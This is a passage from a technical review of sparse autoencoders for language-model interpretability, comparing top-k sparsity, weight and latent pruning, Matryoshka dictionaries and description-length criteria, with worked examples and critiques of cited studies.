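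Structured pruning deletes whole latents, each of which has 4,608 weights on Gemma 2 2B. How much this increases the error depends on the activation function. In the example with pre-activations of 3.0, 2.2, 2.1, 0.4 and −1.0 and directions at right angles, a top-k SAE with k = 2 and a JumpReLU SAE with all thresholds at 2.15 both keep the first two latents, giving a squared error of 5.57. Deleting the second latent raises the error to only 6.00 in the top-k SAE, because the third latent takes its place, but to 10.41 in the JumpReLU SAE, where nothing replaces it.

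The replacement helps reconstruction but complicates interpretation. The third latent now fires on inputs that did not activate it before, so a description written before the deletion may no longer be accurate.

Unstructured pruning can nearly delete latents if Wanda is applied to the decoder. The decoder's inputs are the latent activations, so Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the RMS activation of its latent. A latent with an activation of 5 on one token in 100 has an RMS activation of 0.5, but with the same activation on only one token in 10,000, its RMS is 0.05. Wanda compares weights that lead to the same output, so it prunes a rare latent's weights first because they score far lower. The encoder row remains, so the latent would still count as live while adding almost nothing to the reconstruction.

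### Pruning an old SAE instead of training a new one

In the earlier of their two papers, from 2025, Gupte and colleagues studied whether a pruned model needs a new SAE. They used Wanda to remove half of the weights of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, then compared keeping the original SAE, training a new one on the pruned model, and pruning the original SAE's weights, apparently also with Wanda. They hypothesized that a pruned SAE would behave like a new one. They tested SAEs on the attention output, the output of the MLP (the part of each layer that processes every token separately), and the residual stream.

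On GPT-2 small, they measured only reconstruction error. The error rose slightly when they removed up to 90% of the SAE's weights for the MLP output and the residual stream, or up to about 85% for the attention output. The estimate for normally distributed weights would suggest a larger increase. The SAE's weight magnitude may be concentrated in fewer weights than under a normal distribution, or the error may depend mostly on a few high-variance directions that survive pruning. As Gupte and colleagues point out in their later paper, the average error can stay low while individual latents fail.

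The tests on Gemma 2 2B cover more. These are the results for the residual stream at layer 12, all on the pruned model. The SCR and TPP scores are for ten ablated latents, and the RAVEL score is the average over six pairs such as city and country.

| Measure | Original SAE | 25% of SAE weights removed | 50% of SAE weights removed | New SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.828 | 0.883 |
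| Loss recovered | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| SCR | 0.243 | 0.245 | 0.222 | 0.047 |
| TPP | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| RAVEL | 0.699 | 0.703 | 0.682 | 0.673 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.762 | 0.748 |
| Active count | 82 | 89 | 87 | 4,659 |
| Live latents | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |

Removing a quarter of the SAE's weights changes almost nothing, and removing half does modest damage. The share of live latents stays the same, as expected from the calculation for encoder rows. Wanda also does not seem to have zeroed out the decoder columns of rare latents. With half the weights removed, the average similarity between a decoder column and its closest neighbour fell only from 0.278 to 0.270, and it would have fallen much further if many columns had been zeroed out.

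The comparison can't support Gupte and colleagues' conclusion that pruning the original SAE can replace training a new one, because the new SAE is hardly sparse. It has 4,659 active latents on an average token, twice the number of dimensions in the residual stream, while the others have fewer than 90. With information spread over so many latents, switching off ten of them has little effect, which would explain the low SCR. A well-trained new SAE might do much better. For the same reason, the small gap in reconstruction between old and new SAEs is weak evidence that pruning damaged the model's own features.

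The original SAE did as well as the version with a quarter of its weights removed. Pruning an existing SAE therefore doesn't improve its quality, and it saves storage only if the file format skips zeros. Gupte and colleagues suggest that pruning may act as a regularizer that removes noise, but the RAVEL score rose by only 0.004 on the residual stream. On the MLP output, it fell from 0.61 to 0.57 with a quarter of the weights removed and to 0.49 with half removed.

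Pruning also did more harm at the MLP output by other measures. As removal rose from 25% to 50%, the variance explained fell from 0.633 to 0.539 and the number of active latents from 90 to 62, which is consistent with weaker responses no longer reaching the JumpReLU thresholds. The reconstruction figures for the unpruned SAE at this site are not comparable with the rest, because the language model's loss without any SAE was 5.06 in that run and 3.13 in the others.

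In the paper, loss recovered on the attention output drops from 1.000 with a quarter of the SAE's weights removed to 0.667 with half removed, but the underlying losses are rounded so coarsely that a change of one rounding step accounts for the whole drop. The paper also treats a higher absorption score as better, although the score measures how much of a feature other latents have absorbed. A lower score is therefore better, so the new SAE's 0.355 on the residual stream is worse than the original SAE's 0.106. Pruning half the weights raised the original's score only to 0.111.

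### A penalty that removes latents during training

Pruning can also happen gradually, as a side effect of a training penalty. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a cost for large weights to the loss of a top-k SAE:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_w\left(\|W_{enc}\|_2^2 + \|W_{dec}\|_2^2\right)$$

Here each squared norm is the sum of the squared weights, so this is an L2 penalty. The SAEs also had a constraint that kept every decoder column at length 1. This makes the decoder's part of the penalty constant, so the penalty pushes only the encoder weights toward zero.

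In an ordinary top-k SAE, an unselected latent gets no gradient and doesn't change, but with the penalty, its encoder row shrinks at every step. The main comparison used a small penalty (λ_w = 0.0001). At a learning rate of 0.0003, which is common for SAEs, plain gradient descent would shrink an unselected row by only about six parts in 100 million per step. But SAE training commonly uses Adam, which rescales small gradients to nearly full-sized steps, so a row with no other gradient could reach zero within a few hundred steps. This probably explains how such a weak penalty can remove so many latents.

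Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. At k = 40, the penalty left 1,699 latents alive, or 10%. They count a latent as alive if its encoder row and decoder column have a cosine similarity above 0.1. All 16,384 latents of the unpenalised SAE were alive by this definition, but a latent that never fired would count too, because its encoder row starts out parallel to its decoder column and would never have moved.

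Even after losing 90% of its latents, the dictionary is more than three times as large as the 512-dimensional activation vector. Each token still has up to 40 active latents, so the average latent's firing rate rises from at most 0.24% of tokens to at most 2.4%.

The penalty made SAEs from different random seeds more alike. Jedryszek and Crook paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder and once by decoder. They called a latent shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7. Across three seeds and four values of k from 40 to 320, the penalty raised the shared fraction of live latents from under 2% to about 35%.

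Deleting latents that didn't match could explain part of such a rise, but the number of shared latents apparently rose too, from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 590 (35% of 1,699). The SAEs therefore learned more of the same directions, though a smaller dictionary might have achieved this without a penalty.

The unpenalised SAEs were unusually inconsistent. Fewer than 10% of their latents had a decoder match above 0.7 in another SAE, while Gerasimov and colleagues found matches in about 75% of cases with the same dictionary size on GPT-2. The models and training differed, but the penalty may help less if the SAEs are already more consistent without it.

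An earlier test on images of handwritten digits gave a similar result, with 1,568 latents and an L1 penalty on activations instead of the top-k rule. The L2 penalty raised the shared fraction of live latents from about 2% to 22.5%, but only when the SAE also had the parallel initialization and the fixed decoder length. With neither, the fraction stayed below 3%. In language-model SAEs with BatchTopK, the L2 penalty didn't produce the same split into a well-aligned group and a collapsed one.

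### Whether the surviving latents are more useful

To test what the surviving latents do, Jedryszek and Crook used them for steering, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations while it generates text. They sampled 300 live latents from each SAE at k = 40, had a language model describe them, and steered three texts with each latent that received a valid description. Another language model judged whether the steered text had moved towards the described concept.

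| SAE | Latents with a valid description | Successful outputs | Success rate | Rate if the other latents all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 300 of 300 | 57 of 900 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| L2 penalty | 185 of 300 | 72 of 555 | 13.0% | 8.0% |

The rate doubles among latents with valid descriptions, but 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE had no valid description. Counting those as failures gives 8.0%, which is a lower bound because nobody steered with them. The difference between 8.0% and 6.3% could easily be due to chance. The standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 percentage points even if all 900 outputs in each group were independent, and the three outputs from each latent are not.

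The success rate is higher with the penalty, but the estimated number of successful latents is lower. Multiplying each rate by the number of live latents gives about 1,000 without the penalty and about 140 with it, or 220 at the more generous rate. Many of the 1,000 may be near-duplicates, but someone looking for one specific concept could still be better off with the larger dictionary.

The automated interpretability scores of latents with valid descriptions were about the same in both SAEs. The scores predicted steering success slightly better with the penalty, but the rank correlation was weak in both cases, at 0.14 with the penalty and 0.06 without. Jedryszek and Crook expected the penalty to make decoder columns less similar, and so less likely to interfere. At k = 40, the average similarity among live latents was 0.042 with the penalty and 0.043 without, so they attribute the improvement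 to the removal of redundant latents.

The experiment doesn't include a control SAE with about 1,700 latents and no penalty. Jedryszek and Crook mention this control and suspect it would learn largely similar features. If they are right, the penalty is mainly an automatic way to choose the dictionary size. That would still be useful, because choosing the size now means training several SAEs, though setting λ_w also takes some trial and error.

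### Dictionaries designed to be cut

An ordinary SAE has no natural order in which to delete its latents. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, build one in during training. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained them on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents and five nested sizes: 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and the full dictionary. For each size, the SAE reconstructs the input from the latents up to that point in the list, and the loss adds up the errors:

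$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

M is the set of sizes, $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and $\mathcal{L}_{aux}$ is the usual auxiliary loss that discourages dead latents. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions and the last 34,816 to only one, so the early latents must cover what is most useful overall, while later ones can specialise.

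This also discourages feature absorption. Let the activation vector for "pig" be the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for "mammal" and one for "pig". Suppose the first latent is for mammals, the second is for pigs, and the nested sizes are 1 and 2.

| Solution | Error with one latent | Error with both | Matryoshka loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal latent silent on pigs, pig latent writes both directions | 2 | 0 | 2 |
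| Mammal latent fires on pigs, pig latent adds its own direction | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary SAE's loss includes only the reconstruction error with both latents. This error is zero for both solutions, so the pressure for sparsity favours the first. The Matryoshka loss also includes the error when the mammal latent is used alone, so it favours the second.

With an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter test, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE of the same size. It also used one latent on average to represent a first letter, instead of three. But it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. The advantage depends on the number of active latents, since Stępień and colleagues found more absorption in Matryoshka SAEs than in BatchTopK ones with a target of 320 active latents and a smaller dictionary.

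Cutting a Matryoshka SAE down to one of its nested parts is structured pruning without retraining. Bussmann and colleagues tested this with a dictionary of 36,864 latents, comparing each nested part with a separately trained BatchTopK SAE that had the same size and number of active latents. The separate SAEs explained more variance at every size. They also disturbed the language model's predictions less, although that gap narrowed as the nested part grew. One Matryoshka SAE can therefore replace five SAEs of different sizes, though each nested part is somewhat less accurate than the SAE it replaces.

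The number of active latents per token falls much more slowly than the dictionary size. Keeping only the smallest part, which has 2,304 latents or 6% of the dictionary, reduces the average number of active latents per token from 32 to about 22.

With three nested sizes instead of five, the SAE recovered more of the language model's loss but had more absorption. With ten, it had slightly less absorption but did significantly worse on both loss recovered and automated interpretability. Most of the interpretability tests used the full dictionary, so they don't show how useful the smaller parts are on their own.

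### Selecting a core of latents

The order in a Matryoshka SAE comes from reconstruction, and a latent that reconstructs well may still matter little to the language model. Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, select latents by their estimated effect on next-token prediction. For token u and latent j, the score is

$$s_{u,j} = |a_{u,j}\; g_u \cdot \bar{d}_j|$$

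where $a_{u,j}$ is the latent's activation, $\bar{d}_j$ is its decoder direction scaled to length 1, and $g_u$ is the gradient of the language model's loss with respect to the activation vector. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the latent were switched off, assuming that the loss changes in a straight line. Actually switching off each latent would be more accurate but takes more computation.

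They start from a public Matryoshka SAE with about 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and repeat the following cycle:

- Score every latent in the smallest nested group, plus those already in the core, by the 99th percentile of $s_{u,j}$ over a sample of tokens.
- Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score. This is the new core.
- Copy the core's encoder rows into a new SAE and freeze them, reset everything else to random values, and train again on 500 million tokens.

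The cores selected at the end of the last two of seven cycles had 197 latents in common, or 0.3% of the dictionary. The SAEs that Martin-Linares and Ling then trained with this shared core still had about 65,000 latents. The researchers did not test the 197 latents as a separate dictionary, and the training loss has no term for reconstruction from the core alone. The result therefore identifies a small set of reusable directions but doesn't show that the other latents are unnecessary.

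The 197 latents were also not rediscovered independently, because their encoder rows were frozen during the last cycle. Their selection shows that the same directions remained important after everything around them had changed, which is a weaker kind of stability than finding the same latents from different random seeds.

As a control, Martin-Linares and Ling trained an SAE with a frozen core of 197 random directions. This SAE almost stopped using its core, whereas the SAE with the selected core kept using its own. Random directions are a weak baseline. Comparing the selected core with 197 latents from a single round of selection, or with the 197 most active latents, would show whether running seven cycles is worthwhile.

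The selection worked only in a limited range of k. Few latents carried over from one cycle to the next when k was between 20 and 80, many did at 160 and 320, and training collapsed at 640. The later SAEs with the core of 197 latents matched or beat ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several measures, especially absorption and RAVEL, but their automated interpretability scores dropped sharply at the lowest values of k. In the main comparison, the core latents did not count towards the limit of k active latents. A version that counted them showed the same overall trends.

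Jedryszek and Crook cite the 197 latents to support their own result, arguing that both methods produce a compact dictionary of similar effective size. But 1,699 is more than eight times 197, and the 197 latents were selected from a much larger dictionary that remained in use, while the 1,699 were all that was left.

### Why rare features are at risk

These methods favour latents that fire often, in some cases by construction. A 99th percentile over all tokens is zero for any latent that fires on fewer than 1% of them. A latent that fires on 0.5% of tokens with a huge effect each time therefore can't enter the core, while one that fires on 2% with a small effect can. In an SAE with 65,536 latents and 320 active per token, the average latent fires on only 0.49% of tokens, so a typical latent would score zero even if it were a candidate. In a Matryoshka SAE, the specialised latents are not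 candidates because they lie outside the smallest nested group.

Selection by average activation has a similar bias. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked for latents that carry information about whether a film review is positive, using an SAE with 32,768 latents on Pythia-70M. The statistical test needs more text samples than latents, and Enkhbayar used 4,096 samples, so only the 512 latents with the highest average activation were kept. Enkhbayar selected 129 of them.

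Two of the ten strongest latents fired on only about 5% and 7% of inputs. The latent that fired on 5% had an average activation of 0.161, close to the 0.195 of a latent that fired on 74%, only because its activation was about 12 times as strong as the other's when it fired. A latent that fires on one input in 10,000 would need an activation of about 1,600 to reach the same average. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the filter may miss rare but important features.

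The L2 penalty has no explicit cutoff, but it shrinks every latent at every step, while the reconstruction error can strengthen a latent only on steps where that latent reaches the top k. A latent for a rare feature therefore has fewer chances to recover. Jedryszek and Crook acknowledge that losing so many latents limits uses that need complete coverage, but they don't report which features disappeared.

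The average error over ordinary text would barely reveal the loss of a rare feature. If a feature occurs on one token in a million and deleting its latent adds 100 to the squared error on that token, the average error rises by only 0.0001. Checking whether such a feature survived requires texts that contain it, so someone has to know about the feature before pruning the SAE.

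## Comparing top-k and pruning on equal terms

Roy and colleagues say they chose top-k because, unlike weight pruning, it allows "direct control over feature capacity", which they consider the bottleneck for interpretability. They ran no experiment with pruning to support this, and they list structured pruning and gradual magnitude pruning among the methods they did not test. Whether they are right depends on what "capacity" means.

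### Which capacity each method controls

The claim holds for the active count, since no input can have more than k active latents, but not for the number of live latents. With the same dictionary size and k of 50, Roy and colleagues' own SAEs ended with about 5,400 live latents on one set of images and 3,100 on the other. The dictionary size and the number of non-zero weights don't depend on k.

Pruning the SAE gives equally direct control over other counts. Unstructured pruning sets the number of non-zero weights, and deleting latents sets the dictionary size, which caps the number of live latents. If feature capacity means how many different features an SAE can represent across a dataset, deleting latents limits it more directly than lowering k. Roy and colleagues' reason is a good one for limiting how many latents a person has to examine for one input.

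### Three ways to halve one SAE

Consider a top-k SAE with 2,304 inputs, 16,384 latents and k = 50. Its encoder and decoder each have 2,304 × 16,384 weights, or about 75.5 million together, leaving out the biases. To reconstruct one input, the decoder uses 50 columns, which contain 115,200 weights. Naming the 50 active latents takes

$$\log_2 \binom{16384}{50} \approx 486 \text{ bits}$$

Listing the 50 active latents one at a time would take 14 bits each, or 700 in all, but their order doesn't matter, which saves 214 bits. The table shows the effect of halving the number of latents, the number of non-zero weights, or k. Its storage figures are based on 16 bits per weight.

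| Change | Non-zero weights | Storage | Decoder weights used per input | Bits to name the active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5 million | 151 MB | 115,200 | 486 |
| k lowered to 25 | 75.5 million | 151 MB | 57,600 | 266 |
| Half of the weights set to zero | 37.7 million | 85 MB | about 57,600 | 486 |
| Half of the latents deleted | 37.7 million | 75 MB | 115,200 | 436 |

Setting half of the weights to zero saves less than half of the storage, because the file must also record which weights remain. Recording this with one bit per weight position adds 9 MB.

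Lowering k saves almost no computation. Halving it removes only 0.15% of the multiplications, because the encoder still uses all of its 37.7 million weights. Setting half the weights to zero halves the multiplications, but only on software and hardware that can skip zeros. Deleting latents leaves smaller dense matrices, which are faster to multiply on any software or hardware.

The number of bits needed to name the active latents depends much more on k than on dictionary size, because halving the dictionary saves only about one bit per active latent. Reaching 266 bits just by deleting latents would require cutting the dictionary to about 800 latents, fewer than the input's 2,304 dimensions.

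These savings can't be ranked as they stand, because the three smaller SAEs would have different reconstruction errors.

### Description length

A common unit would make the savings from top-k and pruning comparable. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes using the number of bits needed to send activation vectors. The sender transmits the latent activations for every input but the decoder only once. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, the best is the one with the shortest total message, a criterion known as minimum description length.

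For the activations of one input, they give an approximate upper bound:

$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 m)$$

Here $L_0$ is the active count, $m$ is the dictionary size and $B$ is the number of bits used for each activation's value. For a public SAE on GPT-2 with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and $B = 7$, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 original coordinates at the same precision would take 5,376 bits but would avoid the SAE's 7% loss of variance.

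Their third example is the extreme SAE described earlier, with a separate latent for each input. They report 13,993 bits for it, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. With a dictionary of 50,257¹²⁸ latents, one for every sequence of 128 tokens, the formula gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits. A dictionary that memorised only a dataset of a billion tokens would need 37 bits per token, far fewer than the ordinary SAE. The formula omits the bits needed to send the dictionary, which would rule out memorisation if they were counted.

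*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) also counts the dictionary's bits. Its total has four parts: the bits that identify the active units, the bits for their values, the bits for the remaining error, and the dictionary's bits divided by N, the number of tokens it encodes. The paper applies this measure to SAEs on a vision model and to a variant that selects whole blocks of latents.

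The next table applies this accounting to the SAE above to show when pruning is worthwhile. It leaves out the remaining error and again assumes 7 bits per activation and 16 per decoder weight. For unstructured pruning, it adds one bit per position to record which weights remain.

| Change | Bits per token, N = 1 million | Bits per token, N = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,440 | 836 |
| k lowered to 25 | 1,045 | 442 |
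| Half of the weights set to zero | 1,175 | 836 |
| Half of the latents deleted | 1,088 | 786 |

Over a million tokens, the dictionary is a large part of the message, and deleting half of the latents saves almost as much as halving k. Over a billion tokens, setting weights to zero saves only about a quarter of a bit per token. If the remaining error is Gaussian and spread evenly over all 2,304 dimensions, a 0.016% rise in squared error cancels this saving, because the correction then takes an extra quarter of a bit to send. The encoder doesn't count towards description length, because the receiver needs only the decoder. Description length is therefore a poor measure of what pruning saves in memory or computation.

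*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) builds a cost for each latent into the training objective:

$$\|X - DR\|_F^2 + \lambda_1 \|R\|_1 + \sum_{j} \|r_j\|_\infty$$

X contains the inputs, D is the dictionary, R contains the activations, and $r_j$ lists latent j's activations on all inputs. The middle term is the usual L1 penalty. The last term sums each latent's largest activation, so a latent contributes zero only if it is never used. Such an objective could limit both the number of active latents and the dictionary size.

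### Whether a shorter description means better latents

Description length can favour cleaner latents than the active count does. Take the earlier two-feature example, in which feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both features occur on 40%, and neither occurs on 20%. Two different pairs of latents can reconstruct these inputs perfectly. If a latent is on with probability p, sending whether it is on takes an average of

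$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits.

| Latents | Average active count | Description length |
|---|---|---|
| One for each feature | 1.2 | H(0.8) + H(0.4) = 1.69 bits |
| One for feature 1 alone, one for both features together | 0.8 | H(0.4) + H(0.4) = 1.94 bits |

Minimising the number of active latents would select the mixed latent, even though the description is shortest with one latent per feature. When features nearly always occur together, however, adding a latent for the combination gives the shorter description. If each feature occurs alone on 1% of inputs and both occur together on 20%, separate latents take 1.48 bits, while adding the combined latent reduces this to 0.88. Adding it would be the wrong choice if the studied model represents the two features separately.

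The calculation also assumes that the sender encodes every latent separately. Both pairs in the table would take 1.52 bits if encoded jointly, because they distinguish the same three cases. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify separate encoding by arguing that people need to understand each latent on its own. This is a reasonable requirement for interpretability, but it doesn't follow from compression.

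Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, show that the problem is general if message length is measured only by the number of active latents. They assume that features are orthogonal and that latents are simple sums of features. Under these assumptions, if the best SAE at a given k mixes features, any SAE with unmixed latents and an equally low error must use more active latents. They also treat the SAE's weights as known to both sender and receiver, so pruning does not shorten the message in their framework.

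Little experimental evidence supports description length as a guide to interpretability. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on handwritten digits and compared ones that had the same reconstruction error. The SAE with the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes. Wider dictionaries with fewer active latents learned whole digits, and narrower ones with more active latents learned small spots. They judged the latents by eye and didn't repeat the test on a language model.

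### What a fair comparison would need

No published experiment appears to apply top-k and weight pruning to the same SAE and compare the results. Gupte and colleagues (2025) came closest, pruning JumpReLU SAEs but not comparing them with a top-k SAE. They had also pruned the model being studied, so their results don't isolate the effect of pruning the SAE.

A fair test would leave the studied model intact and start with four copies of one well-trained top-k SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, k should start at about 200 or higher, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs of mixed features below that. The experimenters would gradually lower k in the first copy, set weights to zero in the second, delete latents in the third and leave the fourth as it is. All four would then train further on the same tokens, with the same auxiliary loss against dead latents and with pruned weights held at zero. The fourth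 copy would show how much of any difference came from the extra training.

The copies can match on error but not on all four counts of capacity, since each method changes a different one. The experimenters could tighten each limit until FVU was, for example, 0.05 above that of the unchanged copy, and then compare the latents. Repeating this at two or three levels of error would show whether the ranking depends on how tight the limit is. To choose a practically meaningful level, they could follow Fel and colleagues, who degraded a vision model's activations until performance on other tasks fell. Classification still worked at an R² of about 0.8, while depth estimation required 0.9.

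Several controls would help explain the results:

- Removing the same number of weights or latents at random would show whether the selection rule matters.
- Training a small SAE from scratch would show whether starting large and deleting latents has any benefit. Jedryszek and Crook left out this control.
- Training an SAE from scratch at the lower k would separate the effect of the final k from that of lowering it gradually.
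- Shuffling the decoder columns would show which measures can detect a damaged decoder.

The whole experiment should run from at least five random seeds, and each comparison should be between copies that share a seed. With five independent pairs, Chanin's noise threshold for TPP would fall from about 0.04 to 0.04/√5, or about 0.018. Tests of whether the same latents reappear should only compare SAEs trained from different seeds, because copies of one SAE will resemble each other anyway.

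Running more seeds can't make up for too little training data. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), the study that trained new SAEs on pruned language models, used only 1.5 million training tokens. Each SAE trained for 20,000 steps with at least 2,048 activation vectors per step, so it went through the same data at least 27 times.

*Beyond SAEs* (2026) is a useful example of how to present results. It compares methods at the same dictionary size and number of active latents, and gives reconstruction quality, consistency between seeds, and the numbers of dead and duplicated latents. In one comparison on Pythia-160M with about 32 active latents, the method with the highest R² (0.96, against 0.90 for top-k) had 874 duplicated latents, while top-k had 15. Many duplicates would make pruning look safer than it is, because deleting one of two identical latents does little harm.

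### What to measure

For reconstruction, the test should report FVU and how far the model's next-token predictions move from those of the intact model without an SAE.

Interpretability tests should start with sparse probing, which did best in Chanin's audit. Experimenters should also describe the latents before applying any limit, then check whether those descriptions still predict when the latents fire, because descriptions written afterward could score well even if every latent had changed its meaning. Comparisons should use latents with similar firing rates, since these rates depend on k and affect monosemanticity.

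No single interpretability score is safe to rely on. Mencattini and colleagues derived conditions that any valid measure of mixed features should meet and tested common measures on SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2. None clearly passed, and automated interpretability did worse than much simpler measures. The test should therefore include artificial data with known features, where one can calculate mixing directly:

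$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(1 - \max_{\ell}\, \cos^2(d_i, v_\ell)\right)$$

The $d_i$ are the latents' directions and the $v_\ell$ are the true features. P is 0 when each latent points along a single true feature. A latent that mixes two orthogonal features in a ratio of 60 to 40 contributes 0.31. P covers only the latents that remain, so deleting all but ten perfectly aligned latents would also give 0. A comparison must therefore also report the share of true features that at least one latent matches.

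To test causal effects, experimenters could switch off the latents tied to a concept and measure how the language model's output changes. The baseline should be the same SAE with no latents switched off. Steering vectors should have equal length, because zeroing decoder weights shortens them. Experimenters should include some rare concepts, chosen before they apply top-k or pruning.

Roy and colleagues' preference for top-k would gain support if, at equal error, the copy with a lower k kept more known features and had more precise causal effects than the pruned copies. If the copy with deleted latents did as well as the lower-k copy, it would be the better choice where memory or computation matters.

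The table includes pruning of the studied model for comparison, although it doesn't limit the SAE itself.

| Method | What it limits | What it saves | How it can fail | Check that reveals the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower k in the SAE | Active latents per input | Bits per input, but almost no storage or computation | Latents mix features or die | Similarity of decoder columns across several values of k, and a count of live latents |
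| Set SAE weights to zero | Non-zero SAE weights | Storage and computation, if the system can skip zeros | Latents fire on different inputs or write different directions | Old descriptions tested on the pruned SAE, and the effect of switching off single latents |
| Delete SAE latents | Dictionary size | Storage and computation | Rare features disappear | Texts that contain rare features chosen in advance |
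| Prune the studied model's weights | Non-zero weights of the studied model | Storage and computation for that model, if the system can skip zeros | The model loses features, or the old latents no longer match them | Old SAE compared with well-trained new ones on the pruned model |
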